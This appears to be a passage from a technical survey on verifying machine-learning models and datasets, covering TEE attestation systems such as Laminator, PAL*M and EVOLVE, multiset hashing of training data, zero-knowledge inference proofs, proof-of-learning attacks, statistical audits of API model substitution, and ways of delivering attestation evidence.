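Property attestation is evidence for a statement about a model or dataset, such as "this model was tuned on this data", and not only about the loaded software. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, were the first to build a general system for it on TEEs. They wanted to make the claims in model cards checkable. Laminator works with small classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and runs in Intel SGX enclaves with the help of Gramine. A proof of training takes five steps:

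1. The prover starts an enclave containing Python, the PyTorch machine-learning library and a short script called the measurer. The enclave's measurement covers all of this code.
2. The measurer opens the training dataset, the architecture file and the training configuration. A modified version of Python's file-opening function copies each file into protected memory and hashes it in the same pass, so the host cannot swap the file between the hashing and the training.
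3. The enclave trains the model and hashes the result.
4. The measurer writes the hashes into a short text in the format of a model card, puts the hash of that text into the SGX report's user field, and obtains a signed quote.
5. The verifier checks the quote, then looks up the enclave's measurement in a list of the claims that each enclave may make.

The list in step 5 stops a prover from making a claim about training with an enclave built to measure accuracy. Other Laminator enclaves calculate dataset statistics, such as the ratio of men to women, or score a model for accuracy, fairness and resistance to manipulated inputs. To add a property, a developer writes a measurer script and has someone the verifier trusts certify it.

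The measurements add little time. *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) reports a first test in which a small image classifier trained for 514 seconds and the proof took about 5 milliseconds. Starting the enclave took 36.5 seconds. The later system added at most 0.32% to training time, for a model that finished in 11 seconds, and 0.01% or less for the image and text models. Computing dataset statistics took 0.36% to 2.05% longer. Producing the signature takes roughly the same time for any model, so the percentage is highest for the shortest jobs.

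These percentages are relative to the same work already running in an enclave, which was slow. The models had between 12,000 and 14.7 million weights, and one text classifier with fewer than 2 million took two and a half days to train without a GPU. Laminator also hashes a dataset while copying all of it into protected memory, which is impossible for the largest text collections.

### PAL\*M's definitions

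Several of the same researchers extended the method to large generative models in January 2026. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For each operation on a model or dataset, the paper defines the inputs, the outputs, the claim that connects them, and the hashes that go into the evidence.

| Operation | Claim | What the evidence hashes |
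|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | *D*′ = PreProc(*D*) | The dataset before and after |
| Dataset statistics | *A* = Dist(*D*) | The dataset and the statistics |
| Training | *M* = Train(*D*, *T*, *R*, *K*) | The training dataset *D*, training configuration *T*, architecture *R*, tokenizer *K* and finished model *M* |
| Fine-tuning or quantization | *M*′ = Opt(*M*, *K*, *T*, and optionally an adapter and a dataset) | The original model, tokenizer, configuration, type of operation and new model, plus the adapter and dataset if there are any |
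| Evaluation | score = Eval(*M*, *K*, *D*) | The model, tokenizer, test dataset and score |

Preprocessing has its own proof because developers rarely train on raw data. They remove damaged records, cut the text into pieces of equal length and convert it into tokens, and each change gives the dataset a new hash. Without a proof linking the raw and processed versions, statistics about the raw dataset would not apply to the one used for training.

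A proof of training shows that a specific training program, run on specific inputs, produced the model with a specific hash. Fine-tuning and quantization share one definition because both start with a finished model and produce a modified one. The evidence includes an identifier for the operation, taken from a fixed list, so a prover cannot pass off one as the other. It also identifies the model before and after the change, which shows where the modified model came from. A proof of evaluation ties a score to one model and one test dataset.

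When a GPU is used, the evidence also includes its attestation token. The verifier receives hashes instead of files, so a developer can keep the dataset and weights secret. Hashing hides short values less well, because anyone who has the hash of a secret score could hash every possible score from 0.0 to 100.0 and see which one matches.

TDX measures the programs PreProc, Train, Opt and Eval at launch as part of the virtual machine's image, so they have no separate hashes. The evidence also names the requested operation. The image measurement covers any setting fixed in the image, but a setting that the prover supplies at run time needs its own hash, which the definition of evaluation does not include. A benchmark score can depend on how many worked examples the prompt contains and how the program extracts the answer from the model's text. If the prover can choose these at run time, it can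 try several combinations and submit the best score, and the evidence won't show which combination it used.

Quantization raises a similar problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested activation-aware quantization and treated it as an operation without a dataset, but such methods usually run sample text through the model to find the weights that need the most precision. A different sample can produce different weights, so the sample also belongs in the evidence, and the definition already has an optional place for it.

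### Why a single hash of a dataset on disk is not enough

When a dataset fits in the virtual machine's protected memory, the software can load it, hash it once and use it, because the host cannot change it afterwards. Some datasets are too large for this. The Pile, a text collection, takes up more than 800 gigabytes, while the virtual machine in PAL\*M's tests had 128 gigabytes of memory. Training software therefore usually leaves the dataset on disk and fetches each record when needed, a technique called memory mapping. The dataset library from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, does this by default.

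The host controls the disk, so a dishonest host can defeat a check that hashes the dataset only once. It serves the genuine dataset while the software hashes it, then returns altered records during training. The evidence would contain the hash of the genuine dataset, but the model would have learned from the altered one. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

The software can prevent the attack by hashing each record as it reads it. But training normally reads records in random order, to keep the model from picking up patterns in their sequence. A running hash like the one in a TDX register depends on the order of the entries, so two honest runs on the same dataset would give different hashes, and nobody could publish a reference value.

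### A hash that does not depend on order

A 2003 paper on computer memory contains a solution. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, wanted a processor to detect tampering in memory chips that an attacker controls. They designed hashes for multisets, which are collections where the order of the items does not matter but the number of copies does. PAL\*M uses the version based on multiplication:

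MSH(*M*) = ∏ h(*b*)^count(*b*)

Here *M* is the multiset of records, count(*b*) is the number of times record *b* occurs in it, and h(*b*) is an ordinary hash of the record, treated as a number. The symbol ∏ means multiplying all the results together in a finite field. In the simplest case, this means keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime number *p*.

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the software can hash records as they arrive and multiply each new hash into a running product. It can also multiply the hashes of two collections to get the hash of both together.

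Clarke and colleagues also describe faster versions. One uses XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, but it needs a secret key and does not handle repeated records safely. Two copies of the same record cancel out, so an attacker could replace them with two copies of another. The multiplicative version counts copies correctly and does not need a key, so any verifier with the dataset can recompute the value.

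Because the measurement ignores order, the host can change the order of training without being detected. When the training program asks for record 1, the host can return record 2, and then return record 1 when the program asks for record 2. The program has still read the right records, so the product is correct. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that order can affect a model's fairness, among other things. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with the index that the program requested.

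A small example with *p* = 101 shows the effect:

| Index requested | Honest host returns | Hash | Dishonest host returns | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record 1 | 7 | Record 2 | 45 |
| 2 | Record 2 | 12 | Record 1 | 19 |
| 3 | Record 3 | 30 | Record 3 | 30 |
| Product modulo 101 | | **96** | | **97** |

With the honest host, the product is 7 × 12 × 30 = 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101. If the program requests record 3 first, then 1, then 2, the remainder is still 96. With the dishonest host, the program asks for index 1 but receives record 2, so it hashes a different combination and gets 45 instead of 12. Record 1 gives 19 instead of 7 for the same reason. The product is then 45 × 19 × 30 = 25,650, which leaves a remainder of 97, and the verifier sees that this does not match the reference value.

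Real use needs a far larger prime. With 101, about one altered dataset in a hundred would match by chance, so an attacker could keep trying altered datasets until one matched. The method's security depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which is finding the exponent *x* from *g* and *g*^*x*. This is easy in a small field, and it lets an attacker turn the product into a sum and look for altered records that add up to the right total. PAL\*M uses a 2048-bit prime, for which nobody knows a practical method. Chantasantitam and colleagues prove that a host can supply wrong records without changing the final value only if it has found two different multisets with the same hash.

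The multiset hash exposes tampering only after the developer has paid for the whole training run, and it does not identify the altered record. It also requires the training program to read every record exactly once. If the program needs only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree. To build one, the software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, level by level, until a single hash remains. It can then check any record before using it, but each check takes about 20 steps for a dataset of a million records.

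The multiset hash also leaves out the order set by the program itself, so a developer can pick a random seed that gives a convenient order without changing the hash. If a verifier cares about the order, the training configuration has to include the seed.

Publishers normally give an ordinary hash, such as SHA-256, as a dataset's reference value, but this cannot be compared directly with a multiset hash. PAL\*M therefore offers a proof of binding, in which the software calculates both hashes from the same data and signs them together. Asokan's slides, *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, show that without this proof, a verifier could not connect statistics that use one kind of hash to a training run that uses the other.

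### What the measurements cost

PAL\*M takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds to measure (hash) a record on disk, whatever the operation, so the relative overhead depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B takes about 311 milliseconds per record, so hashing adds little to the total, but calculating statistics takes under 4 milliseconds, so hashing accounts for a large share of the time.

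The table gives the time PAL\*M adds as a share of the total running time. The baseline is the same TDX machine without PAL\*M, so the figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

| Operation | Dataset in memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on BookCorpus (74 million text records) | 0.02% | 42.5% |
| Preprocessing one hundredth of BookCorpus | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 0.01% | 5.6% |
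| Fine-tuning three models of about 4 to 8 billion weights | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Evaluating the three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Evaluating them on translation | 0.1–0.4% | 0.2–0.5% |

The table leaves out quantizing Llama-3.1-8B because that test used no dataset. PAL\*M accounted for 4.8% of the test's running time, mostly from hashing the model before and after quantization.

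Measuring overhead as a share of total running time makes large overheads look smaller than they are. Calculating the BookCorpus statistics took 577 minutes with PAL\*M and 332 without, an increase of 74%. Chantasantitam and colleagues state in their abstract that overhead is below 11% for common operations, but their tables show 11.2% for one MMLU evaluation and 11.4% for a chat session. The MMLU overhead is nearly 13% of the original running time.

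Developers rarely need to run the slow operations on datasets. They can calculate a dataset's statistics once and reuse the proof for every model trained on it. Binding can also be done once and reused. It took 337.5 seconds for one hundredth of BookCorpus, and at that rate the full collection would take more than nine hours.

Many developers can avoid most of the multiset hash's overhead by keeping the dataset in memory. The full BookCorpus took up only 5.5 gigabytes in PAL\*M's test, so it would have fit easily. Memory mapping reduced the memory needed for GPT-2's training data from 2.74 to 0.04 gigabytes, but the machine had plenty to spare. The multiset hash is worth using only for datasets too large to fit in memory.

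Hashing looks practical even for those. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens as in the GPT-2 test, would contain about 15 billion records. At 2.4 milliseconds each, hashing them would take roughly 10,000 hours on one processor core, or ten hours on a thousand. Training a large model on that much text takes far more computation. Hashing can still delay the GPU if records arrive late. When Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned from disk, hashing took just over two minutes but the run became almost eight minutes longer, probably because the GPU had to wait for data.

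Distributed training is the larger uncertainty. PAL\*M's tests used one GPU, whereas developers train large models on thousands. Each machine could hash its own share of the records, and multiplying the results would give the hash of the whole dataset. But the verifier would also need to know that every machine was genuine and that the machines combined their work correctly. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave this for future research.

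Chantasantitam and colleagues cut the hashing time by 47% by replacing the large prime with an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure that gives similar security with shorter numbers. However, the simple method they used takes longer for some records than others, which could reveal something about their contents, so they recommend it only for public datasets.

Sentry uses the GPU to add the hashes of records instead of multiplying them. Gan and Ghodsi report speeds up to 180 times those of a CPU. Sentry also keeps a separate total for each data provider, so it can check a shuffled mixture of datasets against each provider's signature. But its hashes are only 64 bytes long, a quarter of the length of PAL\*M's. Clarke and colleagues warn that additive hashes without a secret key need to be much longer than multiplicative ones. Using longer hashes to make Sentry safer would probably make it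 slower.

The description of Sentry also shows how easily a designer can leave something out of a record. Each image in the dataset comes with a label and a hash, but the hash covers only the pixels. Somebody could relabel every stop sign as a speed limit sign without changing the hash of the whole dataset. To protect the labels, the software has to hash each one together with its image.

### Consent, licences, labels and poisoned data

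A hash cannot show whether someone has the legal right to use a dataset or whether people consented to the use of their photographs. Sharif's proposed record for training data has a field stating that all documents are licensed and another giving the number flagged as poisoned. The issuer fills in and signs both fields, so their reliability depends on the issuer.

Duddu and colleagues leave facts such as a dataset's origin to outside certifiers. A certifier that the verifier trusts signs a statement about the dataset, which it identifies by hash. The TEE's evidence then shows that the developer trained the model on the dataset with that hash.

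A program can answer some questions about a dataset's contents. A developer can use a Merkle tree to prove to a publisher that a certain book was in the dataset without revealing the rest. An ordinary Merkle tree cannot prove that the book was absent. A program in a TEE could search the whole dataset and sign the result, but it would find only what it was designed to look for, so a search for exact copies would miss a paraphrase or a scan full of spelling errors.

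Labels are harder to check. An enclave can correctly count that half the faces in a dataset carry the label "female", but it cannot verify that the labels are right. If the annotators mislabeled faces, the signed statistic will reflect their mistakes. Duddu and colleagues describe a similar problem with differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit what a model reveals about any one person. Attestation can show that the developer ran a program for differentially private training, but not that the program works correctly.

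Poisoned data will pass every later hash check if it was already in the dataset when the publisher hashed it. Sharif cites research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise language models of any size.

Hashes help detect changes made after publication if they cover the data itself. Gan and Ghodsi describe an attack on image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. When a domain name in the list expires, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. A hash of the list would still match, so the change can be detected only if the publisher hashed each image.

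## Tying an output to the model that produced it

A hash of the weights identifies the model that a machine has loaded. A customer who receives an answer also needs to know that this model produced it, so the software has to put the question and the answer into the same signed evidence as the model's hash.

### Evidence for one answer

In PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues define this evidence for a query *q*, a model *M*, a tokenizer *K* and a response *r*. The claim is

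*r* = *M*(*K*(*q*))

which means that the tokenizer turned the query into tokens and the model turned the tokens into the response. The exchange has six steps:

1. The customer sends the query and a fresh challenge *n*.
2. The software in the confidential virtual machine hashes the query. It also hashes the weights and the tokenizer, unless it has already done so.
3. It runs the model and hashes the response while the response is still in protected memory.
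4. It lists the four hashes, the challenge, the name of the operation and the GPU's attestation token, and puts a hash of the whole list into REPORTDATA.
5. The machine produces a quote, and the prover sends it with the list and the response.
6. The customer hashes its own copies of the query and response, looks up the reference values for the model and tokenizer, and checks that everything matches.

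The customer can also pass the evidence on, for example to a regulator, who can check it without contacting the provider.

The definition has no entry for the sampling settings or the random seed. Most services choose each token partly at random, so a provider could run the same query ten times and send the response it likes best, and the evidence would still be valid. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest challenges that expire, which limits the time for retries but still allows some. A stricter remedy is to compute the random seed from the customer's challenge, as *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does in a system for cryptographic proofs. The provider then has almost nothing to choose from, because a given query and challenge lead to one response.

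If the provider adds hidden standing instructions to the query and the software hashes the combined text, the customer cannot reproduce the hash. The software should therefore hash the instructions and the customer's text separately.

### Evidence for a conversation

In a chat, each response depends on everything said before it. If a customer asks "Can I take both together?" and the model answers "Yes", the exchange means little without the earlier messages that named the two medicines. A provider can also save computation by silently dropping the start of a long conversation.

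PAL\*M's evidence for a session therefore adds a hash of the history, the full list of queries and responses up to and including the latest pair. The claim becomes

*r* = *M*(*K*(earlier history ‖ *q*))

The customer can recompute the hash from its own copy of the conversation. Someone who receives the evidence later can ask for the whole history, which makes it harder to present one favourable answer out of context.

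Hashing the text takes very little time compared with hashing the weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested sessions of 50 prompts with three models:

| Model | Size of weights | Running the model | Hashing | Hashing as share of total | Share with a single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 GB | 227 s | 28 s | 11% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 GB | 471 s | 17 s | 4% | 43% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 7 GB | 233 s | 16 s | 6% | 52% |

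For Llama, hashing took 27 seconds with one prompt and 28 seconds with 50, so nearly all of that time was spent on the weights. If the weights stay in protected memory, the software needs to hash them only once, and hashing's share of the total time falls as the session gets longer. At the same speed, 1,000 prompts would take about 4,540 seconds, and hashing would be roughly 1% of that. This extrapolation assumes that each further prompt adds about 0.02 seconds of hashing, as it did in the test. A service that keeps unloading one model to make room for another doesn't get this benefit, because it has to hash the weights again each time it loads them from disk.

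Producing the signed evidence, including the GPU's token, took about 0.9 seconds per session. That is negligible once per session, but requesting new evidence for every answer would add about a fifth to the time an average Llama answer takes. Services can avoid this delay by creating a signing key inside the virtual machine, attesting the key once, and signing each answer with it.

### What can change after loading

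The hash identifies the weights as they were when the software read them. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked PAL\*M's protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. Tamarin found no attack that would let the host make a verifier accept false evidence, but they assumed that the software inside the virtual machine behaves as intended.

Software that serves models has bugs, including serious ones that researchers have found in the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. An attacker who exploits such a bug from inside the virtual machine could change the weights in memory or replace the model's answer with a false one. The launch measurement and the stored hash of the weights would stay the same, so the evidence would still pass every check.

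A virtual machine may also hold several models and a router, a program that sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one. If the evidence lists every loaded model, the customer cannot tell which one answered. Attackers have manipulated routers without changing any code or weights.

Running each model in its own virtual machine solves the routing problem, and a model that fills a whole server already runs this way. This separation does not help against an attacker who gets inside the model's virtual machine.

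### EVOLVE's proof of execution

A proof of execution is evidence that a given operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output. Engineers first built such proofs for microcontrollers, mostly with extra hardware that monitors memory. Confidential virtual machines on server processors lack this hardware. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system that does the same job in software. It consists of a compiler pass that rewrites the program before it runs and a monitor that checks the program's actions as it runs.

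1. **Rewriting the program.** The compiler pass finds the instructions that write to memory and replaces each with a request to the monitor. It leaves alone writes to a function's own temporary variables, which are in a separate part of memory. It also redirects every indirect call, where the program works out at run time which function to run next, because attackers often hijack these calls.
2. **Dividing the memory.** Each model gets its own section at fixed addresses. The input, the output, the monitor and its records go into a protected region.
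3. **Measuring.** The monitor is part of the virtual firmware, the small program that starts first in the virtual machine. TDX measures the firmware, and the firmware measures the rewritten program, so the verifier can check that both are the expected versions.
4. **Accepting a request.** The customer names a model and sends the input. The monitor stores the input, checks that the model exists, and gives that model alone permission to write the output.
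5. **Watching.** For each write, the monitor looks at the address that the request came from, which shows which model's code made it, and at the address that the write would change. It checks the targets of indirect calls in a similar way.
6. **Reporting.** When the model finishes, the monitor puts the input, the output and four flags into the TDX report, and the machine turns the report into a signed quote.

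The flags record whether the run went as it should:

| Flag | Starts at | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0 | To 1 when the monitor starts the requested model |
| Finish | 0 | To 1 when the model returns |
| Memory writes | 1 | To 0 if the program tries to write to the input, the monitor or the flags, or if the wrong code writes to the output |
| Indirect calls | 1 | To 0 if a call goes to another model, or into the protected region anywhere except an approved entry point |

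The verifier accepts the output only if all four flags are exactly 1. A model that crashes halfway leaves the finish flag at 0. If a second model in the same machine writes the answer, the memory flag drops to 0. The main text and the appendix differ on whether the monitor also blocks such a write or only records it, but the verifier rejects the output either way.

Models often share library code, such as the routines that compute each layer of a neural network. This code is outside every model's section, so its writes to the output would normally count as violations. Giving each model its own copy would waste memory, so EVOLVE instead assigns the library to the requested model only for the length of the request, and the monitor treats the library's writes as that model's own.

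The report keeps the input, the output and the flags in separate, fixed positions, so a long output cannot spill into the flags and change a failed one to a passing one. The input includes the customer's choice of model. In the full protocol, the monitor adds the verifier's challenge.

Chantasantitam and colleagues wrote the monitor's checks in F\*, a programming language in which a computer can verify that code meets its specification. One proof, for example, shows that the test for whether address *a* is in a section returns true exactly when start ≤ *a* < end. The proofs cover only these small checks, not the compiler pass or the rest of the monitor, which gathers the addresses and acts on the results.

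EVOLVE's rules also don't protect the model's weights, although the paper names weights altered in memory as one of the attacks that motivate it. The rules protect only the input, the output, the monitor and the flags. A stray write to the weights would pass the checks, and the altered model would write its output with all four flags at 1. A designer could close this gap by keeping the weights in read-only memory or adding them to the protected sections.

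### How EVOLVE performed

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on an Intel TDX machine with two kinds of classifier, decision trees and small neural networks. They trained a small and a large version of each on five public datasets, including measurements of breast tumours and iris flowers. The largest model was 29 megabytes.

| | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per request, compared with no monitoring | 1.07 times | 2.13 times |
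| Highest time for running the model alone | 2.78 times | 6.95 times |
| Extra time to compile the program | 15–17% | 17–18% |

The monitor takes about half a microsecond to check a write, whatever the model, so the slowdown depends on how much calculation the model does between writes. Decision trees write very little. The neural networks for the spoken-letter dataset do a lot of arithmetic per write, and they took 1.19 to 1.31 times as long to run as they did without the monitor. Those for tumours and image segments do little arithmetic per write, and the larger versions took more than six times as long. The delays were still small, at most 1.9 milliseconds per request.

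The paper also calls the overall overhead negligible, since a complete run took about three seconds with or without monitoring. But starting the virtual machine took most of that time. A service starts its machine once and then answers many requests, so the per-request figures are the relevant ones.

The tests did not include large language models or GPUs. A language model could in principle run on a CPU under this method, but each monitored write adds half a microsecond, so a million writes would add half a second. GPUs are harder to support because the compiler pass rewrites only the CPU's program, so the monitor cannot track what the GPU writes to its own memory. NVIDIA's drivers also need an operating system, whereas EVOLVE runs the model directly on the firmware. For now, a customer of a large hosted model can get signed evidence of what the machine loaded and which text the software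 hashed, but not a proof of execution.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Some methods don't require trusting a chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider proves mathematically that a certain model produced a certain output, without revealing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that most of these proofs share.

- **A commitment** is a short fingerprint of the weights that the provider publishes in advance. The provider can later prove facts about the weights but can no longer change them.
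- **The sumcheck protocol** proves that a very long sum has the stated total. Each round halves the problem. The verifier sends a random number, the prover replies with a short formula, and a false total almost certainly leads to a contradiction. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work, consists of such sums.
- **Lookup tables** handle steps that are awkward to write as sums. The prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table of correct values.

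In practice, the prover computes the random numbers by hashing the proof so far, so nobody has to be online to ask questions, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

Proofs have become much faster since 2024, when zkLLM needed about 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights. The table gives the time per token for zkLLM and three systems from 2026. Xia and colleagues report the figures for zkLLM and for Attestable, a commercial system. Solberg reports those for Sable and for FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype.

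| System | Model | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 0.39 s | One A100 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.023 s | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 0.019 s | One H100 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion weights, 16 billion used per token) | 0.009 s | One H100 |

The systems differ in security level and in what they prove, so the table shows only the rough scale. FlashProve's figure, for instance, counts the tokens the model reads. By default, its proof confirms only one output token, the one the model ranks highest after that text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped.

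Even the fast proof systems take far longer than running the model itself. Proving tokens with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. By comparison, attestation slows a model by a few percent. A provider could keep the expense down by proving only a random sample of answers, which the customer picks after receiving them.

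Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, so the system is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are smaller, at about 19 megabytes.

Most of these proofs also require a change to the model. GPUs calculate with rounded decimals, and the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with the number of requests the GPU handles at once. A proof needs one exact answer, so Sable converts the model to whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding rules. The converted Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Converting two newer Qwen models changed their scores on general knowledge and school mathematics tests by less than two percentage points.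 The proof applies to the converted model, so the provider has to serve that version.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the conversion. The provider serves the ordinary model and records its intermediate values. Afterwards it proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct to within normal rounding error. If a share σ of the work is bad, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is

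(1 − σ)^*k*

With σ = 0.5 and 105 checks, the chance of success is about 1 in 4 × 10^31 per attempt. It has to be this small because a provider can discard unlucky attempts and try again. The design allows for 2^64 attempts, which together have less than a one in a trillion chance of success.

A provider that cheats below the threshold will still pass. At the default of 0.5, it could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Song has yet to prove that this version hides everything it should.

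*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a valid proof ties an output to the private weights the provider committed to, but doesn't show that producing it took as much computation as a large model would need. This matters less with a public model, since anyone can compute the commitment from the published weights and check that it matches Sable's.

### Proof of learning and other checks on training

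Researchers proposed proof of learning in 2021 as a way to show, with little computation, that someone trained a model. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training, and records the data used between them. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint.

The weakness is in the word "close". Training on different hardware gives slightly different weights, so the verifier has to accept small deviations, and it repeats only some of the steps to save time. *PoLO* (2025) lists the main kinds of attack that exploit this:

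- An attacker computes a false series of checkpoints designed to pass the replay.
- An attacker who has stolen a finished model invents checkpoints between a random starting point and that model, each close to the last.
- An attacker does the real work only for the steps that the verifier is likely to repeat.
- An attacker finds other data that would produce nearly the same change in the weights, and names that data in the record.

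Researchers published working attacks in 2022 and 2023, so the original scheme should no longer count as proof. *PoLO* replaces the replay with watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights. The developer trains the model in stages, and each stage's watermark depends on the stage before. The verifier checks the watermark and the model's accuracy. The earlier attacks no longer apply because the verifier doesn't replay anything, but the verifier also learns nothing about the training data.

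*Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls the training script, the data and the memory. The method reduces the problem to hashing steps that take little compute. A verifier who knows the starting state then has to trust that those hashes are correct, rather than trusting the whole training run.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover training, but they take much more computation. Xia and colleagues report two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning with a small adapter, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, and a fine-tuning run can have thousands of steps. zkLLMPoT needs less computation because it proves only that the finished model reaches the claimed performance on text that an auditor picks. The computation therefore doesn't grow with the length of training. For a 13-billion-weight model, the measured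 parts of the proof took 131 seconds for 512 tokens. But the proof doesn't show how the developer reached that performance or what data they used, which a TEE can record.

### Statistical tests of a model's identity

A customer whose provider offers no evidence of which model produced an output can still test the text. Newer tests assume that the provider uses a substitute model for only some answers, since that saves money and is harder to notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that the test questions must look like ordinary traffic, or the provider can recognise them and send them to the real model.

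It is hard to tie an output to a model because even honest providers running the same model use different software, add their own instructions and adjust how random the answers are. Cai and colleagues found that a difference in inference software alone could produce a false result in an earlier test, and that the test did no better than chance when a provider used a different model for 20% of its answers.

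*API-TAIL* deals with this by separating changes that affect all the answers from changes that affect a few. The auditor runs a local copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising that model would find each token of an answer. The score for an answer is

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The auditor then adjusts the assumed randomness until the scores average near zero, which removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings, but answers from another model still stand out. The auditor counts the scores above 3 and compares the total with the highest count that honest settings normally produce. For longer answers from Qwen3.8-27B that limit was five, so six or more scores above 3 among 200 answers count as evidence of substitution.

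In simulated audits of 26 endpoints, the test wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. In the same comparison, adapted versions of the rank-based test and of the test that Cai and colleagues examined caught none of the cases with 10% substitution. The comparison comes from *API-TAIL*, the paper that proposes the new test, and used short answers, so the older tests may do better under other conditions.

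The test usually fails to detect quantization, so it is little help to a customer who suspects that a provider has quantized the model. *API-TAIL* also reports results for eight endpoints that served weights stored as 4-bit numbers. With short answers, the test flagged each endpoint in at most 1.3% of audits. With longer answers, it never flagged the three Qwen endpoints, and it flagged the five Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits.

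Tests become more precise if the provider also shares some of the model's internal values, which an auditor with the same weights can recompute and compare. Song notes that the customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden instructions, so this method suits an auditor with special access. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the client needs only a commitment to the weights. The provider commits to all the internal values of a run, then reveals those along one path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds. On Llama-2-7B, committing took 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of the same model. The method is faster than zkLLM, which relies on cryptography, because it relies on a statistical assumption that the paper supports with experiments.

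## Delivering the evidence and checking it

Once a machine has signed its evidence, the customer can check it or leave the checking to a service.

### Two ways to deliver the evidence

The RATS architecture of Birkholz and colleagues separates the verifier, which checks the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result, for example by sending a confidential document. One party can do both jobs. In the background-check model, the prover sends its evidence to the relying party, which then has a verifier check it. In the passport model, the prover first sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed token, and shows that token to each relying party.

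Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, uses both delivery models in a hosted service, Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a proxy program that runs on the customer's side and sends nothing until the evidence passes. The delivery route depends on the processor.

With AMD processors, the service follows the background-check model:

1. The proxy sends a fresh challenge.
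2. The confidential virtual machine returns its evidence and a public key for encrypting requests. The evidence covers this key.
3. The proxy checks AMD's certificates itself. It sends the GPU's evidence to an NVIDIA service, which compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and signs a verdict.
4. The proxy compares all the results with a policy, which is a signed list of the measurements and settings it should accept.

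On Intel processors, the service follows the passport model. The virtual machine answers a challenge from Intel Trust Authority, Intel's checking service. If the evidence matches the policy, Intel issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. The proxy then checks Intel's signature, which policy Intel applied, and whether the token covers the encryption key.

In the background-check model, the evidence is fresher because it incorporates the customer's own challenge, and the customer has to trust fewer parties because NVIDIA is the only outside verifier. But the customer must run the checking software and keep its policies up to date. The proxy downloads new policies from GitHub and verifies the publisher's signature on each, so GitHub could withhold an update but not forge one.

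The passport model suits simple clients, which need to check only one signature, and a single token can serve many of them. But the token describes the machine as it was some minutes ago, and the customer has to trust Intel to run a web service properly as well as to make sound chips. For some evidence about the service, a customer can submit a token to Intel and get back SGX quotes showing that every component that helped issue it ran unmodified code in an enclave. That would expose a rogue operator, though the quotes also depend on Intel's keys.

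A service can have many customers without needing a passport. Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages inside TEEs so that Meta cannot read them, puts the checks in the WhatsApp app. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the app contains AMD's root key, lists of revoked certificates and the minimum firmware versions.

### The checks in order

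Each check relies on the ones before it. For example, until the verifier has traced the signature to the chip maker, anyone could have invented the other fields.

| Check | Fault it catches | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
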